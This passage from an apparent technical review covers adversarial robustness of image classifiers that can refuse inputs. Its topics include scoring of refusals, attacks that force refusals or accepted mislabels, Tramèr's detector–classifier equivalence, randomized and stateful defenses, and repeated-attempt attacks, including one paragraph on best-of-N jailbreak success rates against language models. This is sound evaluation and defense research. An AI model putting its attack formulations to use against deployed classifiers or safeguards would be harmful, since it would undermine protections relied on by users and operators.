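$$s(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big\{\max_{d(x_i,x')\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=\bot\big],\;\max_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\notin\{y_i,\bot\}\big]\Big\}$$

This is the share of images on which the attacker can force a refusal with a change of at most αε or get a wrong label accepted with any change within the budget. At α = 0 it is the error under Tramèr's rule, and at α = 1 every refusal counts as an error. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any such penalty that reaches zero at the edge of the budget, the loss is a weighted average of the curve of this share against α. For a ramp with t = 1, the loss is the area under the curve.

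Their own defense, CPR, uses the same idea as Laidlaw and Feizi's band. It refuses an image if a short search of nearby images finds a different label. The search radius is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10. They chose these radii so that, among unaltered images that the network labels correctly, CPR refuses about 1% on MNIST and about 5% on CIFAR-10.

Rejecting inputs in a band around the decision boundary can prevent successful attacks. Suppose the attack budget is 8, the network labels every unaltered image correctly, and every image is more than 6 away from the nearest label change. The defense rejects every input within 2 of a label change. An image moved by 4 or less is still more than 2 away, so the defense accepts it with the correct label. An image moved by up to 8 gets less than 2 past the boundary, so the defense rejects every image that crosses it. Without the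 band, the attacker could fool the network on every image between 6 and 8 from the boundary.

The table compares the total loss of three kinds of defense, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training. Each defense refuses about the same small share of the unaltered images it would otherwise label correctly.

| Data and defense | Refusals of altered images free | Refusals of changes up to 5% of the budget are errors | Ramp price, t = 2 |
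|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES with a confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| MNIST, CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, TRADES with CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

CCAT's loss rises sharply once refusing inputs with tiny changes counts against it. The other defenses' losses hardly change between the first two columns, and the choice of penalty matters for them only on MNIST, where CPR does best under a step penalty but worse than the simple confidence threshold under the ramp. CPR tends to refuse digits with large changes, which the ramp with t = 2 still penalises, while an adversarially trained network can classify most of those digits.

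For the CIFAR-10 figures in the middle column, five percent of the 8/255 budget is 0.4/255, less than one colour step in an 8-bit image. An attacker who has to submit an 8-bit image can't make a change that small, so those figures measure refusals on inputs that many real systems would never receive.

The more an attacker alters an image, the less Chen and colleagues penalize the classifier for refusing it. Their reason is that a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered image, whereas refusing may be the best it can do with a heavily altered one. That makes the penalty a reasonable way to grade a classifier, but it doesn't estimate how much refusals harm the people who use it. A car that brakes because its classifier refused a road sign brakes just as hard whether the attacker changed the sign a little or a lot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could depend on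 the image as well as the size of the change, and leave that for later work.

### Attacks that aim for a refusal

Scoring refusals properly takes two separate searches per image. The first is for an input anywhere in the perturbation budget that the defense accepts and mislabels. The second is for an input that the defense refuses, within the distance where refusals count as failures. The defense fails on the image if either search succeeds.

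Against CPR, the two searches can use nearly the same formula. Let T(x′) be the nearby image that CPR checks before it answers, and h_j the probability that the network gives to class j. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker looks for an image that maximises

$$\log h_j(x')+\log h_j(T(x'))$$

for some wrong class j, so that the original and the check agree on the same mistake. To force a refusal, the attacker replaces the plus with a minus, which rewards disagreement between the two, and may use any class, including the correct one. Another way to force a refusal is to make the network as unsure as possible, since a small further step will then probably change its label.

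A defense's robust accuracy can depend heavily on whether refusals count as errors. On MNIST, TRADES with CPR had a robust accuracy of 95.8% when refusals of altered digits didn't count as errors. This fell to 0.4% when every refusal within the budget counted and the attack aimed to cause them. The attacker can change a digit by up to 0.3, and the defense then checks another 0.1 around the altered digit, so a label change anywhere within 0.4 of the original can be enough to cause a refusal. The adversarially trained MNIST networks without CPR failed completely at a budget of 0.4, which suggests that almost every digit has a label change within that distance.

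The drop on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 57.2% to 45.9%, because the checking radius there is small compared with the budget.

The choice of refusal attack matters as much as whether one is run. On the MNIST network that combined standard adversarial training with CPR, the attack that rewards disagreement left 65.8% robust accuracy, while one that lowers confidence on both the image and its check left 12.3%. On the TRADES version, the disagreement attack was the strongest of the three. An evaluator who tried only one attack could have overstated robust accuracy by more than 50 points. Most detector evaluations, including those from 2025 and 2026 described above, count only accepted wrong labels and never run a refusal attack.

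### Contests, and attackers without a budget

Two contests announced in 2018 had opposite rules on refusals. In AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, if a model failed to classify a legitimate input, the rules counted that as a successful attack. They also required every classifier to be deterministic, so there were no random answers to score.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a classifier could always refuse an attacker's image without penalty. The aim was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The paper gives the example of a home assistant that misinterprets its owner as wanting to text someone a sensitive message. If it is unsure, it can ask first, but if it is confident, it sends the message.

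In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), a classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers knew everything about the classifier and, with no limit on perturbation size, could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a new photograph or a computer rendering. At least three human judges had to agree unanimously on what the picture showed. A single image that the judges called a bird and the classifier called a bicycle broke the defense. The challenge discarded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

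To stop classifiers from refusing everything, the rules allowed a defense to abstain on at most 20% of a private set of unaltered images and required it to label the rest perfectly. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense that survived for 90 days. The scheme doesn't use robust accuracy, because one confident mistake counts against a defense as much as a thousand would.

The contest seems never to have reached that stage. Brown and colleagues planned to launch it once somebody had beaten a warm-up round with three fixed attacks. According to the project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network on 14 December 2019 that scored 100% against all three, with accuracy measured at 80% coverage. On that page, the organisers still write that they are checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last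 changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing.

Beating the warm-up was a modest achievement, because Brown and colleagues showed that a few lines of code, which add random noise to the image and hide the network's probabilities, stop the two warm-up attacks that change individual pixels. Nobody won or lost under the real rules, so the contest produced no evidence about whether a classifier can avoid confident mistakes while answering on 80% of ordinary images.

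In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that counts refusals against the defense only on natural inputs. Their learner receives labelled training examples from a natural distribution P and the whole set of unlabelled test examples, which an attacker with unlimited computing power may have chosen. It then outputs a classifier that can abstain. If the true rule belongs to a class of limited complexity (one with bounded VC dimension), the classifier makes few errors on the test examples, whatever they are, and rejects few examples drawn from P. It may reject any number of the attacker's examples. Suppose the true rule is "positive between two unknown numbers", and the training examples show positives from 2 to 5 and the next negative at 9. A test point at 7 could be positive or negative, so an attacker who submits only points like 7 will get only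 refusals. This satisfies the theorem, but a business that had to answer those queries would be unable to operate.

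## Can robustness with a reject option be compared with robustness without one?

Suppose defense A always returns a label and reaches 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Defense B can reject inputs and reaches 90% at 8/255 when rejecting an altered image doesn't count as an error. B withstands changes twice as large, but its task is easier because it can reject an altered image instead of labelling it. Tramèr, who gives this example, proves that the two claims are equally strong if computing time doesn't matter. Anyone who had B could build a classifier as robust as A, and anyone who had A could build a defense as robust as B.

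### Robust risk with detection

In these theorems, a detector is any classifier f that can output ⊥, whatever its reason for rejecting. Its robust risk with detection at budget ε is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big]$$

The detector fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the unaltered version, or if it accepts some altered version with a wrong label. Rejecting an altered version never counts as a failure. Robust accuracy with detection is the fraction of images on which the detector does not fail.

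### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector f fails to label a share α of unaltered images correctly, counting rejections as errors, and has a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. Tramèr's main theorem turns it into a classifier g that never rejects, errs on at most a share α of unaltered images, and has a robust risk of at most β at budget ε/2. Given an input x′, the classifier g works as follows:

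1. Run f on x′. If f returns a label, return the same label.
2. If f rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives it.
3. If f rejects all of them, return a random label.

Suppose f does not fail on a penguin photograph x at budget ε, and an attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε/2 away from x.

- If f accepts x′, the label is "penguin", because x′ is within ε of x and f accepts no wrong labels there.
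- If f rejects x′, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and f accepts x.
- Any image z that the search finds is close enough to x to have the right label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, and within that distance f accepts only "penguin".

So g can fail only on images where f fails too. Suppose f makes no accepted mistakes within 8 colour steps of a photograph, and the attacker moves the photograph by 4. Even if the search moves it 4 steps further in the wrong direction, it is still within those 8 steps.

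Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In the same way, a detector that is robust up to distance ε lets g recover the right label up to ε/2.

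### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse theorem turns a classifier g with robust risk β at budget ε/2 into a detector f with robust risk with detection at most β at budget ε. The detector rejects an input x′ if g gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of x′, and otherwise returns g's label for x′.

If g is robust at ε/2 on an image x, it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x, so f accepts x and labels it correctly. If f accepts an altered image x′ up to ε away from x, then g gives a single label to everything within ε/2 of x′. The midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so that single label must be the correct one.

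This detector is the band around the decision boundary that Laidlaw and Feizi used, with the width set to half the budget ε. Half is the best choice under this scoring rule because, by their reasoning, a defense with a band of width ρ fails on images closer to the boundary than max(ρ, ε − ρ), which is smallest when ρ = ε/2.

The exchange is less favourable in this direction, because the detector's accuracy on unaltered images can fall to g's robust accuracy. The detector answers on an unaltered image only if g gives the same label to every image around it. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 75% robust accuracy might therefore yield a detector that labels only 75% of unaltered images correctly.

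### Why an unusable construction is still informative

Nobody can run the classifier g in practice because of the search in its second step. At a radius of 4 colour steps, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 9^3072 neighbours, and the search is over the outputs of a neural network. A gradient search would sometimes find an accepted image, but an attacker would look for inputs where it fails.

People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so we would expect a robust classifier to exist. The theorem is informative because it builds one from the detector as it stands, with no further training data. Anyone who claims that a detector is strong is therefore also claiming that existing data and a lot of computation at prediction time would produce an equally strong classifier at half the perturbation budget.

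Tramèr knows of no way to get robustness from extra computation and cites two pieces of evidence that data is the limit. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that more robust classifiers need more data, however much computing power they have. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Tramèr concludes that readers should be as sceptical of defense B as of defense A, because either B's designers made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or their evaluation is wrong.

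The argument about computation has weakened since 2022. The leading CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard was trained on 300 million synthetic images, which the leaderboard doesn't count as extra data, and is 7.6 points more accurate than the best 2021 network without extra data. Computation during training evidently helps. But the construction uses its computation at prediction time, on an already trained detector, and there is still little reason to expect that to help much.

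### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the comparison to 14 detectors. Some of the detectors' papers reported an error rate close to robust risk with detection. For the others, he calculated an upper bound on that risk by adding three rates measured at one threshold: the classifier's error on unaltered images, the false rejection rate, and the share of attacks that the detector missed. One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, had 5% error, 20% false rejections and 19% missed attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 4. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%.

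The sum can count the same image more than once, so the papers' claims may have been even stronger than this. Detectors reported with only an area under the curve had to be left out, because that number gives no useful bound.

Tramèr then compared each claim with a strong classifier at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 claims, the implied classifier was better. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel implied 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the comparison classifier reached 30%. Another ImageNet detector implied 7%, against 5% for the comparison classifier, so Tramèr's description of the group as "far beyond the state of the art" doesn't fit every case.

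Raghuram and colleagues' robustness claim on MNIST could not be true, because their ℓ2 budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget can often replace one digit with another.

Most of the 14 had been tested only on fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Others faced adaptive attacks that were probably too weak.

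The two that passed were a CIFAR-10 detector by Roth and colleagues, at 66% against 79%, and an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues, at 30% against 55%. Passing is weak evidence in a detector's favour, because the check can expose implausibly strong claims but can miss false claims that are modest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken the detector by Roth and colleagues in their 2020 study of thirteen defenses.

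### The same check with today's classifiers

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Another entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack reduces it to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a network that isn't on the leaderboard. It also reports 86.06% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

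These budgets differ from the ones in Tramèr's review, but they are still enough to decide several cases, because a network can't be more robust at a large budget than at a small one. Any network with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 would have at least 81% at 8/255, well above the current record.

The table covers the eight CIFAR-10 detectors in the review, by Ma and Liu and by teams led by Yin, Feinman, Miller, Raghuram, Roth, Lee and Li. The claimed figures are lower bounds.

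| Detector | Budget ε | Claim with rejection at ε | Comparison classifier at ε/2 | Verdict today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Still too high |
| Feinman | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Might now pass |
| Miller | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Almost certainly too high |
| Raghuram | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Almost certainly too high |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Very probably too high |
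| Roth | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Still passes |
| Lee | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Still too high |
| Li | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Still too high |

The less certain verdicts depend on the size of the gaps. The best accuracy at 8/255 is now roughly ten points above that of the 2021 network Tramèr seems to have used for comparison, so probably no one has closed a 45-point gap. The Ma and Liu claim would require 96% accuracy under attack, but the network by Wu and colleagues classifies 95.76% of unaltered images correctly. Only the seven-point gap for the Feinman detector looks small enough to have closed, but Carlini and Wagner defeated that detector in 2017.

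Tramèr's opening example is more dated. The comparison network with 79% accuracy at 4/255 seems to be one that scores about 64% at 8/255 and 88.5% on unaltered images, so its accuracy at 4/255 is three fifths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. If the network by Wu and colleagues follows the same pattern, it would score about 87% at 4/255. A claim of 90% would then be a few points above the best classifier, compared with eleven points in 2022.

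### The comparison in a practical defense

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) implemented the classifier-to-detector construction with a gradient search instead of an exhaustive one. It rejected an image if the search found a differently classified image within 2/255 of it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small adversarially trained network scored 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it. Adding retraining on the attacked test images, without their labels, raised the score to 73.9%.

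Palumbo and colleagues present their 73.9% as an improvement on 66.6%, the best figure then known for a classifier that always answers. Both figures are for a budget of 8/255, but only the 73.9% allows rejection without penalty. By Tramèr's conversion, the 73.9% should be compared with the 79% that a classifier could reach at 4/255, which is higher. They also make this comparison, to check that their result isn't suspiciously high.

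The gain from rejection alone is also uncertain. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network with rejection kept 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack but 45.8% under an attack designed to cause mistakes that the network accepts, barely above the 44.8% without rejection.

Tramèr's theorem also doesn't cover defenses that retrain on the test images, because it assumes a fixed detector that g can query without limit. For this setting, Palumbo and colleagues prove a different relation between robustness with and without rejection. If some classifier of the chosen type is perfectly robust at 2ε, retraining alone can withstand a budget of ε, and retraining with rejection can withstand 3ε. The guarantee holds only if their procedure finds a classifier that meets the conditions, which it may fail to do.

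### How far the equivalence extends

The theorem's most obvious gap is that the classifier it builds from an efficient detector is inefficient. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, so the theorem doesn't rule out efficient detectors for them. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) models attack and defense as a protocol between parties with limited resources.

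For image classifiers, the best evidence that the factor of two holds in practice comes from certified defenses, because their robustness figures are proved and don't depend on the strength of an attack. Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robustness at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The factor of two also depends on free rejection. If every rejection counts as an error, the comparison is trivial, because replacing ⊥ with an arbitrary label turns the detector into a classifier that is at least as robust at the same budget ε. Chen and colleagues' step penalty, which forbids rejecting changes smaller than a fraction α₀ of the budget, falls in between. A small change to the proof gives a classifier that is robust at

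$$\frac{(1+\alpha_0)\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

The search now only has to reach within α₀ε of the original image, because f accepts everything in that range. At α₀ = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the equivalent classifier budget is 4.2/255. Scores that leave rejected images out of the denominator can't be converted this way, because they don't record how many images the defense rejected.

Tramèr writes that the results extend easily to randomized detectors, but gives no proof. They do extend, though the obvious method, which applies the theorem separately to the deterministic detector given by each random draw r, works only against an attacker who sees the draw. If the attacker must commit to an image before the draw, searching for an accepted image after the draw can go wrong. A detector might accept a different wrongly labelled image on every draw, so the search can always find one even though any particular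 image rarely fools the detector.

The remedy is to search over probabilities. Let a be the chance that the detector fails to label the unaltered image correctly, and b the highest chance that any version within ε fools it. Given x′, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ and returns the label that the detector gives to any of them with the highest probability. The search includes the unaltered image, which the detector labels correctly with probability 1 − a, and no wrong label in the search has a probability above b. The classifier is therefore right whenever a + b < 1.

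The share of images with a + b ≥ 1 can't exceed the average of a + b. So if a randomized detector has an average a of 10% and an average b of 15%, there is a deterministic classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at half the budget. Evaluators can use this to check average robustness, but they can't get the right b from a single lucky run or from a majority vote taken only during measurement.

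Tramèr leaves open whether a similar proof could show that randomness at prediction time doesn't help classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues settle part of this by showing that a deterministic classifier can always match a randomized one against a committed attacker when there are two labels, but sometimes can't when there are three or more.

The proofs also require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so they don't cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image. The usual measure of a patch is the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

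### What RobustBench admits

A public leaderboard would be the natural place to compare the two kinds of defense, but RobustBench keeps most defenses with a reject option out. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry:

- The classifier must have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere. Rounding the input, for example, makes gradients vanish, and attacks that work without gradients are weaker.
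- It must be deterministic, because averaging gradients over random draws isn't reliable enough for a standard test.
- It must not run an optimization loop when it makes a prediction. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need a loss designed for the particular defense.

Croce and colleagues worry that defenses that break these rules often hinder standard attacks without becoming much more robust. The project's description on the RobustBench code page exempts defenses with provable guarantees from this criticism. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable benchmark to an open one, and they say they will lift the restrictions if someone develops a standard evaluation that works for the excluded defenses.

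AutoAttack, the standard attack, can overestimate the robustness of a defense even when the defense satisfies the rules. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of a single gradient-free attack reduced it to 7.40%. The benchmark now flags a network when the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

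RobustBench's rules do not mention rejection, but a classifier must output one score for each class, and the evaluation takes the class with the highest score as its answer. The classifier therefore cannot return ⊥, and a detector's designer could enter only the underlying classifier. Defenses that reject images near a decision boundary would usually also break the rule against optimization loops, because they search for a label change before each answer.

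The leaderboard tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 8/255, which makes Tramèr's check harder to carry out. A detector tested at 8/255 has to be compared with a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which the leaderboard doesn't list for CIFAR-10. The designer would have to download one of the leading networks from the benchmark's library and attack it at 4/255.

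## What changes when the attacker can try again?

Most of the scores so far count one attempt per altered image. Lucas and colleagues study a persistent attacker, who resubmits the same image until it works once. They call this attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The threat model suits systems where queries take few resources and carry no risk, and where one success is very valuable to the attacker.

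As in any-of-N scoring, the classifier withstands N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the image's fooling probability. With p = 0.01, the classifier has a 99% chance of withstanding one attempt, 90% for ten and 37% for 100. (Lucas and colleagues use p for the chance of a correct label, so they write pᴺ.)

### Fixing the random seed

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. If the defender picks one seed and resets to it before every query, every query gets the same draws and the classifier becomes deterministic. For an image with fooling probability p, the chosen seed gives the correct label with probability 1 − p, and resubmitting the image never changes the label. With p = 0.05 and ten attempts, the fixed-seed classifier is correct every time with probability 95%, compared with about 60% for a classifier that makes new draws for each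 query.

This advantage is an average over seeds. Lucas and colleagues write the inequality as though it held for every image, but a classifier fixed to an unlucky seed misclassifies an image on every attempt, and the randomized classifier then does better on that image. The argument also applies only when the attacker resubmits exactly the same image. An attacker who changes the image between attempts is running an ordinary search against a deterministic classifier.

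They tested the idea on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they ran the underlying network on 100,000 noisy copies, divided the predicted labels into groups of n, and took a vote in each group. The share of groups that voted for a wrong label gives the image's fooling probability. At n = 100, the number used in the original method, each image gets 1,000 votes. For the fixed-seed version, they took a single vote per image and kept it.

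The randomized version was less robust than the fixed-seed version at every n, including 100, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts grew. The paper describes no adversarial changes to these images, so the fall seems to come from resubmitting ordinary test photographs.

Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are two labels and a single noisy copy of an image gets the wrong one 40% of the time. A vote of 100 copies, with ties counted as correct, is wrong about 1.7% of the time. But an attacker succeeds 16% of the time with ten attempts and 82% of the time with 100.

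### Does a defense need randomness at all?

Lucas and colleagues also claim more broadly that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defense. They built fixed-seed versions of three published defenses and attacked both versions of each on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent.

For randomized smoothing, the fixed-noise and random-noise versions had the same robust accuracy once each answer combined predictions on about five noisy copies of the image. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from combining predictions near the original image, and that whether the attacker can predict the noise doesn't matter. The second defense adds random noise to the image and then adjusts it to get a better score from an energy-based model, a network that rates how typical an image is of its training data. The fixed and random versions of this defense were also almost identical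 at four perturbation sizes.

The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. Its robust accuracy was 67% with the same noise on every query, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with three, the same as the original random version. Lucas and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the cleaning, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%.

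The DiffPure result only weakly supports their claim. Robust accuracy fell by 21 points when the noise stopped changing, so randomness contributed something in this test. The 83% is also suspicious, because a second noise pattern shouldn't add much protection if the attacker knows both. The attacker can average the loss over the two patterns, as EOT does, for twice the computation per step. The 16-point gain suggests that the attack often tuned the image to one pattern and the classifier then used the other.

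In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) removed this mismatch by using the same noise to build the attack and to score it. They tested a defense of the same kind on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With fresh noise on every run, the defense kept 71.9% accuracy against a plain gradient attack and 59.3% against EOT. With fixed noise that the attacker knew, it kept 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise cut accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

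The gap between 67% and 23.7% may be partly because the two teams fixed different sources of randomness. Lucas and colleagues reset the seed for the noise DiffPure adds at the start, which they describe as its only random component. But the standard diffusion process also adds a little noise at every cleaning step. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who knew the starting noise, the cleaning-step noise, or both. The standard version lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both. A variant with deterministic cleaning steps lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker knew just the starting noise. If Lucas and colleagues fixed only the starting noise, their 67% still includes some protection from randomness.

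So the claim holds for smoothing and the energy-based model but not for DiffPure. Liu and Wei treat the fixed-noise figure as the true robustness and attribute any accuracy above it to a failure of the attack's gradients. That is right if the attacker sees the noise draw before choosing the image. If the draw is fresh and secret and the attacker has only one attempt, DiffPure's accuracy might be higher than 23.7%. EOT shows only that it is at most 59.3%.

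Whether a defender should fix the seed therefore depends on whether the attacker is more likely to learn the seed or to resubmit. Lucas and colleagues concede that smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the fixed seed. They recommend that anyone proposing a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic version, which is good advice even if the defender intends to keep the randomness.

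Resubmission could also reverse the DiffPure comparison. If every altered image had a 12% chance of fooling the random version on each attempt, four attempts would bring that version from 88% down to 60%, below the fixed version's 67%. If 12% of the images always fooled the random version and the rest never did, it would stay at 88% after any number of attempts. One run per image isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

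### How many runs does the evaluator need?

An evaluator can save computation by running a defense only a few times on each image and estimating what would happen over many attempts, but *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on this. If the attacker may submit a fixed altered image M times, and each submission independently succeeds with probability p, the image's robustness is (1 − p)ᴹ. An estimate of this number that is correct on average for every p exists if and only if the evaluator makes at least M independent runs.

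The average value of any score calculated from N runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, because each run contributes one factor of p or 1 − p. The target (1 − p)ᴹ has degree M, so the average of a score based on fewer than M runs can't equal it for every p.

With N ≥ M runs, of which n gave a wrong label, the best unbiased estimate is

$$\hat{R}_M=\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The estimated chance that the classifier withstands M attempts is the share of all possible sets of M runs, chosen from the N runs, that contain no wrong label. If one of ten runs was wrong and the attacker gets five attempts, the estimate is 50%, because half of the possible sets of five leave out the wrong run. When M = N, the estimate is 1 if every run was correct and 0 otherwise, which is the same as any-of-N scoring.

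Wang and colleagues prove that raising the observed share of correct runs to the power M, the number of attempts, overstates robustness on average when N, the number of runs per image, is no larger than M. For example, if each run has an error probability of p = 0.05, the true robustness against ten attempts is 60%. With one run, the observed share is either 0 or 1, and raising it to the tenth power changes neither, so the estimate averages 95%. Testing more images doesn't reduce this bias, because the estimate is too high on average for every image, but using more runs per image does.

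Their example is a laboratory whose face recognition system allows five attempts. In their test of this case, estimates were badly off with one run, varied widely with two, and became stable and accurate with five or more. If the attacker has unlimited attempts, any image with a fooling probability above zero eventually succeeds, and no finite number of runs can establish that the probability is exactly zero.

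Some evaluations of language models report how often an attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They criticise a study that reported 89% for one attack and 31% for another, because the first figure used the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second used a single response. When they sent unmodified harmful requests to one model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for its best attack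 on that model, though with a different judge. Even when the number of attempts is the same, a comparison can be invalid if the automatic judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

### When a failed attempt can end in a ban

So far, failed attempts have cost the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads to a ban with probability b, and otherwise has no effect. Let P be the chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban, with no limit on attempts. The attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability 1 − s − b, ends up back where they started:

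$$P=s+(1-s-b)\,P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P=\frac{s}{s+b}$$

If the attacker stops after N attempts, success on attempt k requires k − 1 attempts with no effect and then a success, which has probability (1 − s − b)ᵏ⁻¹ s. Adding these up for k from 1 to N gives

$$P_N=\frac{s}{s+b}\Big[1-(1-s-b)^N\Big]$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s = 0.05) and a 20% chance of getting the attacker banned (b = 0.20), an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds 20% of the time, and one with ten attempts succeeds 19% of the time. Without bans, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time, twice the rate for unlimited attempts with bans.

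Rejection helps the defender more in this setting than when evaluators score each image once. If every rejection leads to a ban, a detector that stops only one attempt in five caps this attacker's success at 20%, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. The same detector looks weak in an ordinary evaluation.

With bans, the strongest attack also depends on the number of attempts, whereas without them the same image is best for any number. For example, a second image with s = 0.02 and b = 0.02 is worse than the first for one attempt and slightly worse for ten (17% against 19%), but with unlimited attempts it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the first. If there are bans, the evaluator therefore has to fix the number of attempts before searching for the strongest attack.

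A banned attacker may be able to open another account. With A accounts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\Big(\frac{b}{s+b}\Big)^{A}$$

In the first example, the attacker's chance of success is 49% with three accounts and 89% with ten. The attacker loses b/s = 4 accounts on average before succeeding, so the ban protects the system only as far as accounts are expensive or hard to get.

Bans also affect ordinary users. If a detector rejects 5% of unaltered images and the service bans users at the first rejection, about 40% of honest users will be banned within ten images. The 5% false rejection rate common in research on detectors is far too high for this use.

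### Defenses that remember earlier queries

An attacker who can't see inside the network usually needs many queries to find an image that works, and those queries tend to resemble each other. A stateful defense looks for that resemblance, so it can work even if the classifier is deterministic. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a defense that stores past queries, compares each new one with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

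Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first version of a stateful defense in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The defense stores each account's queries and flags a new one if its average distance to its nearest stored neighbours falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the training images if users submitted them in random order, and note that a real service may need a lower rate. The service cancels an account when it detects an attack. They assume that each new account requires some resource, such as a valid credit card or phone number, and measure the defense by the number of detections before the attack succeeds, which is the number of accounts the attacker loses.

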